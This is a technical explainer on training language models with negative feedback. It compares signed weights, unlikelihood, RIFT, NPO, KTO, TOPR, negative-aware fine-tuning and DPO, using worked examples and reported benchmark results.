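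Several papers warn that this ends in collapse, in which the model loses its general ability to write useful text. Liu and colleagues mention numerical overflow and the loss of what the model learned from good examples. Their main results compare RIFT, their bounded alternative, with established methods rather than the naive loss, so the proof is stronger support than their description of collapse. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), which develops a reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, also warns that negative examples can cause catastrophic failure. It notes that removing them, which is equivalent to giving them a weight of 0, makes the objective bounded and training stable.

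More direct experience comes from unlearning, the attempt to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. *Forgetting* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work and reports that some methods based on gradient ascent damaged the models' output well beyond the knowledge they were meant to remove. One common response is to add a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour on other data, but this takes more computation and adds another setting to tune. Another is to make the penalty on an unwanted answer fade as the model becomes less likely to give it, as RIFT and negative preference optimisation (NPO) do.

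### Harmless tokens in a bad answer

A weight on a whole answer applies to every token in it, even though most of the tokens in a bad answer are usually fine. In the earlier example, fine-tuning left the shop's chatbot giving the right answer 40% of the time and the wrong one 7.5% of the time.

For simplicity, we treat the opening as a single choice between "You have" and rambling, and give each position its own logits. One step of size 1 against "You have 90 days" then cuts the probability of "You have" from 50% to 27%. After that opening, it cuts the probability of "90" from 15% to 3.4% and raises that of "30" from 80% to 94%. The probability of "days" hardly changes, because "days" was almost certain to follow "90" and the step lowers a token's logit by one minus its probability. The wrong answer falls to 0.9%, but the right answer also falls, from 40% to 25%, because the two answers share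 an opening.

If the step penalises only "90", the probability of the opening stays at 50%, while the wrong answer falls to 1.7% and the right one rises to 47%. Penalising the whole answer makes the mistake slightly rarer, but largely by making the chatbot less likely to answer the question.

A good answer to the same prompt can prevent some of this damage. If the file also contains "You have 30 days" with a weight of +1, the two pushes on the opening cancel exactly, because they apply to the same tokens after the same text. If the file contains only complaints, nothing cancels the negative pushes. Long reasoning is harder to handle, because one mistake can make an answer wrong even when its other steps are sound. Liu and colleagues list this as a limitation of RIFT, which also gives each answer a single weight, and suggest scoring individual steps instead.

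### Choosing which tokens to penalise

Taheri and colleagues give the tokens within an answer different signs. Their method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a helper model on a separate sample of the data.
2. For every token in the main training set, measure how much lower its loss is under the helper than under the original model.
3. Rank the tokens by this improvement, label the top 70% positive and label the other 30% negative.
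4. Train the original model on the main set, raising the probability of positive tokens and lowering that of negative ones.

The idea behind the ranking is that a token which becomes easier to predict after some training probably belongs to a general pattern, while one that doesn't may be noise. The loss in the final step is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \bar{\ell}_{\text{positive}} - \lambda\, \bar{\ell}_{\text{negative}}$$

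where each $\bar{\ell}$ is the average cross-entropy loss over one group of tokens. The coefficient $\lambda$ starts at zero and rises steadily to about 0.25 by the end of the single pass through the data.

They trained three Llama models on a mixture of five public instruction datasets and averaged the scores on five tests of truthfulness, yes-or-no questions, logic, multilingual questions and maths word problems. They compared penalising the negative tokens with masking them, and also ran versions of both methods that sorted whole answers into positive and negative.

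| Training method | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 30.4 | 46.9 | 51.0 |
| Mask whole answers | 30.9 | 46.4 | 52.2 |
| Penalise whole answers | 31.6 | 48.3 | 54.7 |
| Mask tokens | 32.4 | 48.8 | 55.1 |
| Penalise tokens | 34.9 | 52.2 | 59.3 |

Penalising tokens beat penalising whole answers by 3.2 to 4.6 points. It also beat masking tokens by 2.5 to 4.2 points, so the negative updates helped beyond cleaning the data. In that comparison, masking used its best setting, which kept only half of the tokens. When it kept 70%, as the penalising method did, masking scored 48.4 on the 3B model. The gains were uneven across tests, and about half of the 3B model's advantage over masking came from the multilingual questions, where its score rose from 47.6 to 56.4.

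The whole-answer penalty did not cause a collapse either, and it did better than ordinary SFT on all three models. This is probably because the penalty was weak. The negative term never had more than a quarter of the positive term's weight, and the learning rate fell as $\lambda$ rose. Ignoring a short warm-up, the penalty was therefore strongest halfway through the run, when it pushed about a sixteenth as hard as a full weight would at the full learning rate.

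Whether $\lambda$ rose during training mattered more than its exact final value. The best constant $\lambda$ that Taheri and colleagues tried on the 3B model was 0.0001, which scored just under 50, compared with 52.2 for the rising schedule. Rising schedules with final values from 0.15 to 0.45 all scored between 51 and 52.2. A developer who wants to try negative weights should probably start with one much closer to zero than −1 and gradually make it more negative.

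Results were more sensitive to how the tokens were selected. When the researchers labelled only 40% of the tokens positive, performance dropped considerably, which they attribute to penalising tokens that carried useful information. Performance also dropped when the set of negative tokens was small, so the method may work less well for someone with only a few hundred complaints. Training the helper and scoring the tokens increased the total time for the 3B model by about a third, from 205 to 270 minutes.

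The experiment also differs from such a developer's situation because its negative tokens came from ordinary instruction data, and no one had judged them to be wrong. They were the tokens that the helper had learned least about. That kind of score would not necessarily pick out "90" in "You have 90 days", since the mistake may be just as easy to learn as the correct figure. Where a corrected version of the answer exists, comparing the two would identify the wrong word more directly, and the developer could penalise that word and mask the rest.

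## Penalties that stay bounded when a bad answer has no good counterpart

A plain weight of −1 pushes an answer down at full strength however rare the answer has become. The usual cure is to keep the direction of that step and shrink its size. For a bad answer $y$, a gradient step then has the form

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, c\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

A plain weight of −1 fixes $c$ at 1. In the bounded methods, $c$ falls towards zero as the answer becomes less likely. These methods differ mainly in whether $c$ depends on the answer's probability alone or on how that probability compares with the one a reference model assigns to the same answer.

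Since the direction stays the same, the squeezing effect can still occur, and a smaller step only limits how far it goes.

### Penalties that fade with the probability itself

The oldest of these methods is unlikelihood training, which Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, designed to stop language models repeating themselves. For a bad token with probability $p$, it minimises

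$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlikelihood}} = -\log(1 - p)$$

The unlikelihood loss reaches its minimum of zero when the token's probability is zero. Its slope with respect to the token's logit is $p$, so a step of size 1 lowers the logit of a 5% token by 0.05, while a weight of −1 would lower it by 0.95. The comparison reverses for a likely mistake, such as a token at 60%, where unlikelihood lowers the logit by 0.60 and a weight of −1 lowers it by 0.40.

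A simpler option is to minimise $p$ itself, the linear penalty that Liu and colleagues chose for RIFT. Its slope with respect to the token's logit is $p(1-p)$, which is largest when $p$ is 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1.

| Bad token's probability | Push from a weight of −1 | Push from unlikelihood | Push from a linear penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
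| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 15% | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Because of the softmax, a linear penalty barely corrects a model that is 99% sure of a wrong token, while unlikelihood corrects it strongly. Liu and colleagues overlook this when they argue that the linear penalty corrects confident mistakes strongly, though they are right that it corrects unlikely ones gently. They rejected unlikelihood because its loss goes to infinity as $p$ approaches 1, and they report that it often made training diverge. For a single token, the size of unlikelihood's gradient on the logit never exceeds 1, so the cause may have been numerical, such as a probability rounded up to 1.

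Welleck and colleagues tested unlikelihood on a model that they had trained on Wikipedia articles. When the model always chose the most probable next word, 44% of the four-word sequences in its continuations were repeats, against 0.6% in human text. They tried two remedies. In the first, they trained a model from scratch with an added penalty on words that had already appeared in the passage, unless the word was the correct next one. This cut repeats to 28%. In the second, they had the original model write 100-word continuations and penalised the words in any repeated phrase, alternating this at random with ordinary training. After 1,500 updates, repeats had fallen to 14%, and to 6% in a model that received both remedies. The model's ability to predict real text hardly changed. The second remedy also cut repeats in GPT-2 from 51% to 4%.

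Repetition is unusually easy to target because a simple program can find the offending words, whereas someone has to mark them for a stored complaint. If a developer instead applies unlikelihood to every token of a bad answer, the most predictable tokens get the strongest push down, and these are often harmless. In the shop chatbot's "You have 90 days", the opening has a probability of 50%, "90" has 15% and "days" has nearly 100%. Unlikelihood pushes them down by 0.50, 0.15 and almost 1, so the mistake, "90", gets the weakest push.

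### The linear penalty on long answers

Liu and colleagues define RIFT's loss on whole answers. Good answers keep the ordinary log loss, and bad ones, with a negative reward $r$, get the linear penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RIFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\left[r \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\left[r\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The second term can never fall below $r$ for any one answer. Unlike the log loss, it is also proportional to how much the bad answer lowers expected reward.

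Under this formula, the penalty becomes negligible for long answers, because the factor $c$ is the size of the reward times the probability of the whole answer. An answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, has a probability of less than one in a billion, so training is practically the same as SFT on the good answers. However, in the appendix that justifies the penalty, Liu and colleagues reason about the probabilities of individual tokens. Penalising each token separately would still have an effect on long answers, so we can't tell from the formula alone how strong the penalty was in their experiments.

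They sampled eight answers to each of several thousand maths problems from the model they were about to train. Correct answers got a reward of +1.0 and wrong ones −0.2. The table gives average accuracy on seven maths tests.

| Model and training problems | Rejection sampling | DPO | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 25.6 | 31.0 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, NuminaMath | 35.9 | 35.8 | 37.7 |
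| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 45.8 | 40.7 | 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, NuminaMath | 45.4 | 46.7 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 42.4 | 41.6 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, NuminaMath | 39.0 | 41.6 | 42.9 |

RIFT had the highest average in every row. It beat rejection sampling by 11.4 points in the first row but by only 1.8 to 3.9 points in the others, so the first row is a poor guide to the gain a developer should expect.

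Neither comparison isolates the effect of the penalty. Rejection sampling used the same correct answers, but with five times the learning rate and different training software. Each DPO pair combined a sampled answer with the textbook solution, and preferred the sampled answer whenever it was correct, so in many pairs DPO trained the model away from a correct textbook solution.

The strength of the penalty also made little difference. With rewards of −0.2, −0.5 and −0.8 for wrong answers, the 1.5B model averaged 37.5, 36.8 and 37.2 over three runs, and the scores varied by more than a point between runs. Liu and colleagues interpret this as robustness, but it could also mean that the penalty contributed very little. A run with the penalty set to zero and everything else unchanged would distinguish the two explanations.

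RIFT does have a clear practical advantage because it needs no reference model. Peak memory when training the 1.5B model was 20 GB, compared with 43 GB for DPO.

### Penalties that fade relative to a reference model

The length problem goes away if the loss measures how far an answer's probability has fallen since training began. The ratio $\rho = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ starts at 1 for every answer, long or short.

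Negative preference optimisation (NPO), from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, uses this ratio. It is the DPO loss without the chosen answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \rho^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad c = \frac{2\rho^{\beta}}{1 + \rho^{\beta}}$$

The loss cannot fall below zero. The factor $c$ starts at 1, the same as for a plain weight of −1, and shrinks as $\rho$ falls, sooner when $\beta$ is larger. When the answer is a thousand times less likely than under the reference model, $c$ is about 0.67 with $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.002 with $\beta = 1$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent.

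The right $\beta$ depends on the length of the answer. With $\beta = 0.1$, $c$ drops to 0.01 only when the answer is about $10^{23}$ times less likely than before. That is far more suppression than a three-token answer needs. In a 200-token answer, each token's probability has to fall by just under a quarter to reach that point. With $\beta = 1$, each has to fall by less than 3%. Training then practically stops, and a slightly reworded version of the bad answer may still be quite likely.

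The next table returns to the four tokens from the squeezing example and shows the result of five steps of size 1 against D.

| Penalty on D | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Weight of −1 | 98.0% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.001% |
| NPO, $\beta = 1$ | 81.3% | 14.1% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Unlikelihood | 62.9% | 24.1% | 9.3% | 3.7% |

NPO makes D rare and does much less damage to B and C than the plain weight. Unlikelihood barely changes B and C, but so far it has also barely reduced the probability of D.

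This difference matters for old complaints. NPO's first step is as strong as a plain negative weight even if the model already gives the answer only once in a million times, because the ratio of the model's probability to the reference model's is still 1. Unlikelihood and the linear penalty give such an answer almost no weight. Checking each complaint's log probability before training is therefore as important with NPO as with a plain negative weight.

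In *As Simple as Fine-tuning*, Mao, Li and colleagues (2024) propose a related token-level loss called bidirectional negative feedback. For a bad token, the push starts at one minus the token's probability under the reference model and then shrinks in proportion to the token's current probability. The loss needs no $\beta$ and no paired answers. They report that it did about as well as the best existing methods on two question-answering benchmarks and damaged reasoning less. On WildBench, a chat benchmark, their version of Gemma 2 9B was rated 1186 and the DPO version 1181. On the usual reading of such ratings, a gap that size means winning just under 51% of comparisons.

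### What NPO achieved in unlearning

Zhang and colleagues developed NPO for unlearning. They prove that, in a simple classifier, gradient ascent moves the parameters away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, whereas under NPO the distance grows with the logarithm of that number. The parameters still drift under NPO, but slowly enough that it matters much less when training ends.

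Their main test was TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. They took a Llama 2 7B chat model trained on all 200 and tried to make it forget some of them. The goal was to match a model trained on only the remaining authors. They used a statistical test to compare the two models' responses to questions about the forgotten authors, and counted a p-value above 0.05 (no clear difference) as meaningful forgetting.

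Gradient ascent soon made the model produce gibberish. When the model had to forget two authors, the results of gradient ascent peaked at the sixth gradient step and then deteriorated sharply. With ten authors to forget, only versions of NPO passed the test. With 20, only NPO combined with ordinary SFT on the authors to be kept passed, and it preserved most of the model's general ability. With more weight on the SFT part, the same combination also passed when the model had to forget 50% or 90% of the authors.

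Raising the weight of the SFT term from 0 to 2 improved both forgetting and general ability, but raising it from 2 to 5 made forgetting less effective. Zhang and colleagues suggest that SFT preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the particular facts. For the same reason, mixing in ordinary good examples would probably help someone with a file of complaints, even though the NPO loss doesn't require any.

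However, success on TOFU is not quite what most developers want. A model that was never trained on facts about an author will usually make up an answer, so the ideal result on this benchmark is a fluent answer with the wrong facts, which is what the successful models produced. If a shop's chatbot were trained to forget "You have 90 days" in the same way, it might give customers another wrong number, such as 60.

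### Using answers marked good or bad

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) also measures each answer against a reference model, but it learns from good answers as well as bad ones. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. The loss for one answer is

$$\ell(x, y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\left[1 - \sigma\left(\beta(\log\rho - z_0)\right)\right] & \text{if } y \text{ is good} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\left(\beta(\log\rho - z_0)\right) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad} \end{cases}$$

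where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set the weight of good and bad answers. The reference point $z_0$ estimates how far the policy as a whole has drifted from the reference model. To compute it cheaply, KTO matches each prompt in a batch with the answer to a different prompt, averages the values of $\log\rho$, and replaces a negative average with zero.

Because the sigmoid lies between 0 and 1, each bad answer contributes between 0 and $\lambda_U$ to the loss. The push is strongest when $\log\rho$ equals $z_0$ and fades on both sides. If $z_0$ is zero and a bad answer has become a thousand times less likely, the push is 89% of its initial strength with $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.4% with $\beta = 1$. KTO's push also weakens if a bad answer has become much *more* likely, whereas NPO's factor then rises towards 2. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this an advantage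 because an answer that becomes much more likely despite training against it may be mislabelled. The disadvantage is that KTO may fail to correct such an answer when its label is right.

They tested whether the sigmoid helps by replacing it with a straight line. The result is in effect the plain signed loss, with weights of +1 and −1, because $z_0$ contributes no gradient. They trained a 7B model on UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the model scored 46.3 before this training, 52.6 after KTO and 6.1 after the straight-line version. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the straight-line version scored 42.0, against 53.5 for KTO and 39.0 before training, and on MMLU it scored about one point below KTO. A developer who monitored only GSM8K and MMLU would have missed the collapse on BIG-Bench Hard.

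KTO compared well with DPO in the same setting, where DPO scored 40.0 on GSM8K and 44.1 on BIG-Bench Hard. To check that KTO wasn't benefiting from hidden pairs, the researchers trained Mistral 7B with only one answer per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. Its answers won 63.1% of comparisons with the reference answers in the dataset, against 60.0% for DPO on the full pairs. Each figure has a margin of error of almost four points, so the result shows that KTO works without pairs but not that it is better than DPO. In another test, the researchers discarded 90% of the good answers and raised the weight of the rest to compensate, and a Llama 7B model still did better than the same model trained with DPO.

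*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (TOPR) treats good and bad answers differently. Good ones get the ordinary SFT update. For bad ones, *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* multiplies the negative update by the ratio between the answer's probability under the current policy and under the model that generated it, and truncates the ratio at 1:

$$c = |r| \min\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)},\, 1\right)$$

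Here $\mu$ is the model that generated the answer. When a bad answer has become a thousand times less likely, its update has a thousandth of its initial strength, which is close to NPO with $\beta = 1$. The paper proves that the factor must be able to fall to zero. With any positive floor, even 0.01, the objective becomes unbounded again.

"Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE" compares its method, TOPR, with DPO, PPO and "naive REINFORCE". Each method trained Llama 3 8B for a single pass on a fixed set of its own answers to GSM8K training problems. Sixteen answers were sampled per problem, with a reward of +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. Naive REINFORCE, which here uses these rewards as signed weights, helped at first, but the model later collapsed, and by the end most of its outputs lacked the line stating a final answer. PPO soon stopped improving. DPO did well, and TOPR did best.

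Truncation at 1 mattered less than the fading. Removing the truncation barely changed TOPR's accuracy, because the training software already capped the size of the gradients. When the researchers raised that cap a hundredfold and made 60% of the examples bad, the version without any truncation left the model worse than before training, while TOPR still improved it.

TOPR and KTO lead to conflicting advice about how much weight bad answers should get. For KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving good answers between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones. With TOPR, accuracy peaked when good answers made up only 10% to 20% of the total weight. The settings may explain the difference, since TOPR's answers came from the model in training and a program could check them, whereas KTO's answers came mostly from other sources and were judged by people or models. Ethayarajh and colleagues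 also say that bad answers may deserve more weight where avoiding harm matters most, as with toxic language. A developer will probably have to try several ratios.

### Fitting the mistakes with an implied model

*NFT* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) bounds the penalty differently. Its method, negative-aware fine-tuning, applies ordinary maximum likelihood on the bad answers to a second, implied model that produces mistakes. It never explicitly trains the main model to make a bad answer less likely.

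Suppose the chatbot has already written "You have" and continues with "30" 60% of the time, "90" 30% of the time and "60" 10% of the time. Only "30" is right, so the model's success rate $r_q$ is 0.6. Its behaviour is then a mixture of two policies. One is always right, and the other is always wrong and picks "90" three times out of four:

$$\pi_{\text{old}} = r_q\, \pi^{+} + (1 - r_q)\, \pi^{-}$$

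The developer wants $\pi^{+}$. Rearranging the equation gives the negative policy that any candidate $\pi_\theta$ for $\pi^{+}$ implies:

$$\pi_\theta^{-} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}} - r_q\, \pi_\theta}{1 - r_q}$$

At the start of training, $\pi_\theta$ is the old model and gives "90" a probability of 30%, so the implied negative policy does too. If $\pi_\theta$ cuts "90" to 10%, the implied probability rises to (0.30 − 0.06) / 0.4, or 60%. If $\pi_\theta$ cuts it to zero, the implied probability reaches 75%, the true share of "90" among the mistakes. Training the implied negative policy to predict mistakes therefore lowers their probability under $\pi_\theta$. The loss on a bad answer has a floor, because the answer's probability under $\pi_\theta$ cannot fall below zero. Chen and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the best solution is exactly $\pi^{+}$.

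The practical version applies the formula token by token, because the probability ratio for a whole answer varies too much. It also limits the penalty on a bad token that has become more likely during training. When the researchers relaxed that limit, performance got worse, which they describe as overpenalising mistakes.

They trained two Qwen models on about 17,000 maths problems and averaged the scores on six tests.

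| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6 | 29.6 |
| Rejection sampling | 48.3 | 52.8 |
| Negative-aware fine-tuning | 51.7 | 59.2 |
| DAPO | 51.2 | 59.9 |

DAPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm descended from PPO. All the methods for the 7B model used the same data, infrastructure and general settings, unlike those in the RIFT experiments. The 3.4-point advantage over rejection sampling is therefore better evidence than the RIFT results that the bad answers themselves helped.

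Judged by what has to run during training, the method that Chen and colleagues call supervised learning is reinforcement learning, because it repeatedly samples new answers and needs a verifier to mark them right or wrong. While the policy still matches the model that generated the answers, the method also has the same gradient as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that compares each answer with others to the same prompt. Like rejection sampling, Chen and colleagues' method learns nothing from prompts where every attempt fails.

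### Data requirements and outside tests

The table lists what each method needs.

| Method | Feedback it uses | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood | Bad tokens marked within a text | Ordinary training text |
| RIFT | Answers with positive or negative scores | Nothing more |
| NPO | Bad answers alone | Reference model; in practice, good examples too |
| Bidirectional negative feedback | Answers marked good or bad | Reference model |
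| KTO | Answers marked good or bad | Reference model |
| TOPR | Answers with positive or negative scores | Each answer's probability under the model that wrote it |
| Negative-aware fine-tuning | A right-or-wrong verdict on each new answer | Fresh samples and an automatic verifier |

TOPR requires the probability of each answer under the model that generated it. This is easy to compute for a model's own past answers if the developer has kept that version of the model, but an answer written by a person has no such probability.

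The figures above for RIFT, TOPR, negative-aware fine-tuning and bidirectional negative feedback all come from the teams that proposed them. Other teams have also tested KTO, with mixed results. Liu and colleagues measured a KTO score of 35.8 with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, well above DPO's 31.0 and slightly below RIFT's 37.0, although DPO's unusual pairs make the gap between KTO and DPO hard to interpret. In Zhang and colleagues' unlearning tests, KTO did not produce meaningful forgetting when the model had to forget 10% of the authors, even with SFT on the rest.

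Later papers often restate the original claims without testing them. *SLIME* (2026), which proposes another preference loss, repeats in its background section that KTO can match or exceed DPO without pairs. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) likewise repeats that NPO's lower bound makes unlearning more stable. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies KTO to diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of writing them one by one.

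## How direct preference optimisation penalises the rejected answer

DPO also lowers the probability of bad answers, but it pairs each one with a better answer to the same prompt. Its penalty on the bad answer weakens once the better answer has gained enough probability relative to it, whereas NPO's weakens once the bad answer has become much less likely than it was before training. *Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the method and derived it from the objective that PPO pipelines use.

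### From a reward to a policy

Suppose a reward function $r(x, y)$ scores every possible answer. The objective is a policy that earns a high reward while staying close to the reference model:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x, y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the reference. Written out, the KL term is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. Dividing everything by $-\beta$ turns the problem into minimising the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$. That average equals $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$, where

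$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is smallest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Its probability for each answer is the reference probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

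Suppose the shop's chatbot has written "You have" and continues with "30" in 60% of cases, "90" in 30% and "60" in 10%. The reward is 1 for "30" and 0 for the others. With $\beta = 0.5$, the multiplier for "30" is 7.39, and the best policy gives the three continuations probabilities of 91.7%, 6.2% and 2.1%. "90" is still three times as likely as "60" because the two have the same reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier is about 22,000, and the two wrong answers have a combined probability of about 0.003%.

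For real text, $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute. PPO avoids the problem by sampling answers and improving the policy gradually. Rafailov and colleagues instead rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \rho^*(y) + \beta \log Z(x), \qquad \rho^*(y) = \pi^*(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

In the example with $\beta = 0.5$, the first term is 0.21 for "30" and −0.79 for "90", and the second term, $\beta \log Z$, is 0.79 for both. Leaving out the second term makes both rewards 0.79 too low, but the difference between them is still exactly 1.

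### From a preference to a loss

That difference is all a preference pair can reveal. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, assumes that the probability of preferring one item to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected one and $\sigma$ the sigmoid function. Equal rewards give a 50% chance of either choice, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. If we substitute the rearranged reward, both answers contribute the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, since they share a prompt, and it cancels. Putting the model in training in place of $\pi^*$ and taking the negative log probability of the recorded choices gives the DPO loss:

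$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \rho_w - \beta \log \rho_l\right)\right]$$

$\rho_w$ is the policy's probability of the chosen answer divided by the reference model's, and $\rho_l$ is the same ratio for the rejected answer. The loss is the standard one for training a reward model, with $\beta$ times the log ratio in place of the reward model's score. Researchers call that quantity the implicit reward.

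The derivation assumes a policy that can represent any distribution over answers. Real models can't, as Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) point out in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. They construct a tiny model that starts with equal probabilities for three answers, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. Its single parameter can raise the first answer's probability only by lowering the second's. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO raises the first answer's probability and so lowers the second's, even though the second has the highest reward. With $\beta = 2$, the second answer's probability falls from 33% to 19% and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.88, although the preference labels are sound. In their analysis, reward modelling followed by reinforcement learning would not lower the average reward.

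A real model has far more than one parameter, so this example proves that the failure can happen but not that it is common. It does suggest checking which kinds of comparison make up most of a preference dataset. If most pairs contrast a mediocre answer with a terrible one, the loss contains little information about the best answers.

### One weight for two pushes

The gradient of the loss shows what happens to the rejected answer:

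$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w \left(\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right)\right], \qquad w = \sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$$

where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers. The first term in the inner brackets is an SFT step on the chosen answer, and the second is the reversed step on the rejected one. DPO therefore applies the signed weights +1 and −1 to the pair, scaled by a common factor, $\beta w$. The weight $w$ is the probability that the implicit rewards currently give to the wrong choice, so it shrinks as the model learns the pair.

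With $\beta = 0.1$, a pair might go through these states. The margin is the difference between the two implicit rewards, which equals 0.1 times the difference between the log ratios.

| State of the pair | Chosen log ratio | Rejected log ratio | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Moving the wrong way | −1 | +1 | −0.2 | 0.798 | 0.55 |
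| Partly learnt | +2 | −8 | 1.0 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| Well learnt | +2 | −28 | 3.0 | 0.049 | 0.05 |

At the start of training, the policy and the reference are identical, so both log ratios are zero, the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$ and the weight is 0.5. In the third row, the chosen answer is about 7 times more likely than under the reference, and the rejected one is about 3,000 times less likely. The margin is $0.1 \times (2 + 8) = 1.0$, which reduces the weight to a little over half its initial value. In a 200-token answer, a fall of about 4% in each token's probability is enough to make the whole answer 3,000 times less likely.

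The loss and the weight depend only on the gap between the two log ratios. Log ratios of −3 for the chosen answer and −13 for the rejected one would therefore give the same loss of 0.313, even though the chosen answer would have become less likely. DPO can also stop lowering the probability of a bad answer that is still common, if the probability of the good answer has risen far enough.

Because the two answers share one weight, their pushes cancel over any shared opening. For "You have 30 days" and "You have 90 days", the pushes on "You have" are equal and opposite. At the next position, they raise the logit of "30", lower that of "90" by the same amount, and leave every other logit unchanged. This avoids the side effect of a plain penalty on "90", which would raise all the other logits. Later tokens follow different text, so the pushes no longer cancel. The downward push then acts alone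 on the rest of the rejected answer, where it can cause the squeezing effect that Ren and Sutherland measured.

### Whether the two pushes are equal

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that DPO concentrates too much on the rejected answer. They differentiate the loss with respect to each answer's raw probability instead of its logarithm, which divides each answer's gradient by that probability. In an example from *AdaDPO* (2026), the chosen answer has a probability of 0.10 and the rejected one 0.02, so by this measure the gradient on the rejected answer is five times as large.

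The imbalance depends heavily on the choice of measure. Training changes probabilities indirectly, by adjusting parameters, and in Ma and colleagues' simplified model a DPO step moves the two logits by equal amounts. With the probabilities from the *AdaDPO* example, a small step of that kind raises the chosen answer's probability by about four times as much as it lowers the rejected answer's. A fivefold difference in this derivative therefore does not mean that DPO suppresses bad answers five times as strongly as it promotes good ones. Ma and colleagues do report better results from a reweighted loss, which may be a good reason to try it.

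How much each push contributes may also change during training. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected the finished model's answers to held-out prompts. At each earlier checkpoint, they calculated whether each push moved the model towards those answers or away from them. On prompts like those in the training data, the upward push contributed most of the movement towards the answers. On prompts from a different collection, the upward push contributed more at first, and the downward push contributed more later.

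Moving towards the final answers isn't necessarily an improvement, so the researchers also removed each push during the phase when it moved the model away from those answers. The win rate fell in both cases, which suggests that the opposing push was a useful restraint. A version of DPO that gradually shifted its emphasis from the chosen to the rejected answers beat standard DPO on three models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

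### What beta controls

Rafailov and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ for most experiments and 0.5 for summarisation. According to OpenAI's guide, $\beta$ can range from 0 to 2, and higher values keep the model closer to its previous behaviour. They do this by making the weight in the loss fade faster as the difference between the log ratios grows. For the weight to fall to about 0.05, the log ratios must differ by 30 when $\beta = 0.1$, but only by 3 when $\beta = 1$.

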